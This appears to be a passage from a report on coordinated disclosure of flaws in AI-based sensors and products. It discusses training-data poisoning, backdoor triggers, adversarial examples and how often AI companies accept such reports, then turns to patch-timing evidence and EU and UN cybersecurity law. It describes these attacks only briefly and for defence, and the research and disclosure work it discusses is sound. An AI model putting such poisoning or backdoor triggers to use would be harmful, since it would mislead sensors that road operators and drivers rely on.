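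Lohn and Hoffman conclude that researchers should inform users and their security teams as well as makers, since users may have to protect themselves. For example, a road authority could add a weighbridge or a second kind of sensor. Informing users seems right for most sensors with learned weaknesses. Their advice to provide working attacks more often is riskier. They reason that defenders need attacks for testing, while attackers gain little because attacks on trained models are unreliable. The claim that attackers gain little seems weaker now that Sato and colleagues have hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

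### Repairing the training data and replacing the model

After a poisoning attack, the maker must repair the training pipeline (the process that collects and labels data and trains the model) and replace the poisoned models already in use. These two jobs can finish months apart.

To repair the pipeline, the maker would find and correct the wrong labels and close the route they came in through. The image hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended are this kind of repair. They protect later downloads but don't fix a model already trained on altered images.

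To replace the model, the maker would retrain it on the corrected data, test it class by class on trusted recordings, and install it on every device. Suppose a firm has 400 roadside microphones that it can't update remotely, and its technicians can visit 10 a week. The last poisoned model would stay in use for 40 weeks after the new one was ready. If the firm could send updates by radio, as Sensys did, installing the new model might take days.

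*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of security, legal and AI experts. It notes that a model's weaknesses may be short-lived if the model learns continuously from new data. The next round of training might remove the damage if the maker's pipeline is clean, but it could bring the weakness back if the pipeline still accepts bad labels.

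The two jobs also affect when to publish. Repairing the pipeline stops readers of a paper from repeating the attack, so publication can often follow soon after. But anyone who learns a backdoor's trigger can use it on every poisoned model still in service, so the researcher should withhold the trigger until the maker has replaced the models, or at least until operators have stopped relying on them. Simple label flipping has no trigger, and the affected models misclassify trucks whether or not anyone reads the paper, so operators need to know as soon as possible.

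### Whether AI companies accept these reports

A researcher may find no one willing to receive a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel. This gap is worrying for poisoning attacks because customers use these platforms to prepare data and train models.

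Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

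Very few companies mention poisoning in their policies, though those that do usually accept reports of it. At most six of the 264 companies explicitly invited such reports. Others might accept one under a general security policy, and a policy doesn't show whether the company would fix anything. The sample came from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in categories such as language models, AI applications and data science tools, so it is weak evidence about companies that make cameras or traffic detectors.

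Eight companies said they excluded certain reports for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and two because they couldn't patch the problem. Refusing a report because no patch exists is the opposite of what Lohn and Hoffman recommend, since users may need the warning most when there is no patch.

*FLARE-AI* proposes a reporting system that would make it easier to reach several recipients. The paper surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and found that researchers often had to fill in different forms for each company. The proposed system uses a single form with six required fields and suggests suitable recipients. The researcher can then send the same report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

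In principle, one report about the roadside microphone could reach the manufacturer, the firm that trained the classifier and a national security agency. However, the reporting system's designers built it for general-purpose AI and have left better support for flaws that spread through shared training data to future work. They also haven't measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up the handling of reports. The system could help most where a maker would act but never hears of the problem, and it would have made little difference with Sensys.

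One of their findings suggests that publicity affects how recipients set priorities. Companies and coordinating organisations said they needed to know whether a researcher had published a flaw or was about to. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about this.

### Whether disclosure makes software companies faster

The statistical evidence is old and comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, concluded that disclosing a flaw makes its vendor release a patch sooner. This supports the view that publication puts useful pressure on makers.

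*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses data that Arora and colleagues released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. It concludes that patches took 35% longer on average when a flaw was private, after allowing for severity, year and type of vendor. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws. The post suggests that this comparison is misleading, because people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

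The post seems to have the direction of its result backwards. Its analysis uses a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to appear at any moment if none has appeared yet. A positive number means a shorter wait, and the number for private reporting was positive on average. The numbers for severe flaws and open-source software were also positive. If positive numbers meant longer waits, vendors would have been slower to fix severe flaws, which contradicts the post's explanation of the raw figures. The 35% should therefore mean that patches for privately reported flaws appeared at a higher rate.

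That average also combines years with opposite results. For a flaw of typical severity, the post's figures imply that vendors patched private flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation in patch times. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the post's conclusion, but it isn't strong evidence against Arora and colleagues either.

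Both analyses are observational. People chose which flaws to publish, and they may have published some because the vendor was already slow. Vendors in 2003 also faced different expectations from vendors today, who often have a fixed deadline. For sensors, even a reliable estimate of patch times would cover only the maker's part of the delay. Researchers would also need to record when operators installed each update, as Cerrudo tried to do in San Francisco.

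### Weaknesses that operators left open

Operators can leave a known weakness open for years even when the fix is simple. IOActive's *Fifteen Years of Exposure* (2026) describes attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in several European countries in October and November 2026. The first attacks reportedly affected about 700 supermarkets in France. Attackers changed the temperature settings and defrosting controls, and some retailers reported temperatures of 50°C.

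Researchers had warned about industrial equipment on the open internet since at least 2011, when Eireann Leverett identified more than 7,500 such devices. By January 2014 another project had catalogued more than two million internet addresses that might belong to industrial equipment. IOActive cautions that a reachable device isn't necessarily vulnerable, and that the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of devices. The company does security assessments, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem as serious.

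In August 2026, about two months before the attacks, the security company Claroty published research on flaws in one maker's refrigeration controllers. IOActive doesn't say that the attackers used those flaws, and investigations were still under way in November. The order of events doesn't prove that publication caused these attacks, just as it doesn't prove that publication caused the Sensys update.

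Attacks on Polish energy companies in December 2025, which affected at least 30 wind and solar sites, give clearer evidence about operators. The attackers used default passwords to get into several kinds of equipment and loaded corrupted software onto some controllers. Some of those controllers could have checked the software before accepting it, but nobody had switched the check on. At sites where operators had given each control computer its own administrator password, the attackers failed to break into those computers.

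The makers had already provided some of the protection these sites needed, so another private report would have achieved little unless the makers persuaded customers to change their settings. Researchers who find a similar problem in a sensor should try to reach operators directly, perhaps through a national security agency, and tell them which setting to change.

### What the law required in late 2026

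The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national authorities since 11 September 2026, but most of its requirements to fix flaws don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the reporting deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available.

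TechTarget explains that an actively exploited vulnerability is one that attackers have used in a real attack. A researcher who fools a microphone with a laser in a laboratory therefore wouldn't trigger the duty. If a haulage firm used the same flaw to get overloaded trucks past a bridge, the 24 hours would start when the manufacturer found out.

The duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, and that a media report can trigger the reporting deadline. Publishing evidence of real attacks could therefore force a maker to notify the authorities, even if it had ignored private reports.

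Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, expect the reporting rules to increase pressure on companies to fix flaws. Direct requirements start in December 2027, when the full product rules apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities during a product's support period, adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. These requirements generally won't cover products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them, so many sensors already installed beside roads will be exempt.

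The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, which instead applies UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU, Regulation 155 has covered new types of car since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker must show that it monitors attacks and vulnerabilities and can deal within a reasonable time with any that need a response. It must also report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year.

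The regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairs, and carmakers initially decide which flaws need a response. A carmaker that learned today of an attack like McAfee's tape would have to assess it, but might decide that warning drivers was enough. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and the 2016 Teslas that McAfee tested are too old for it to cover.
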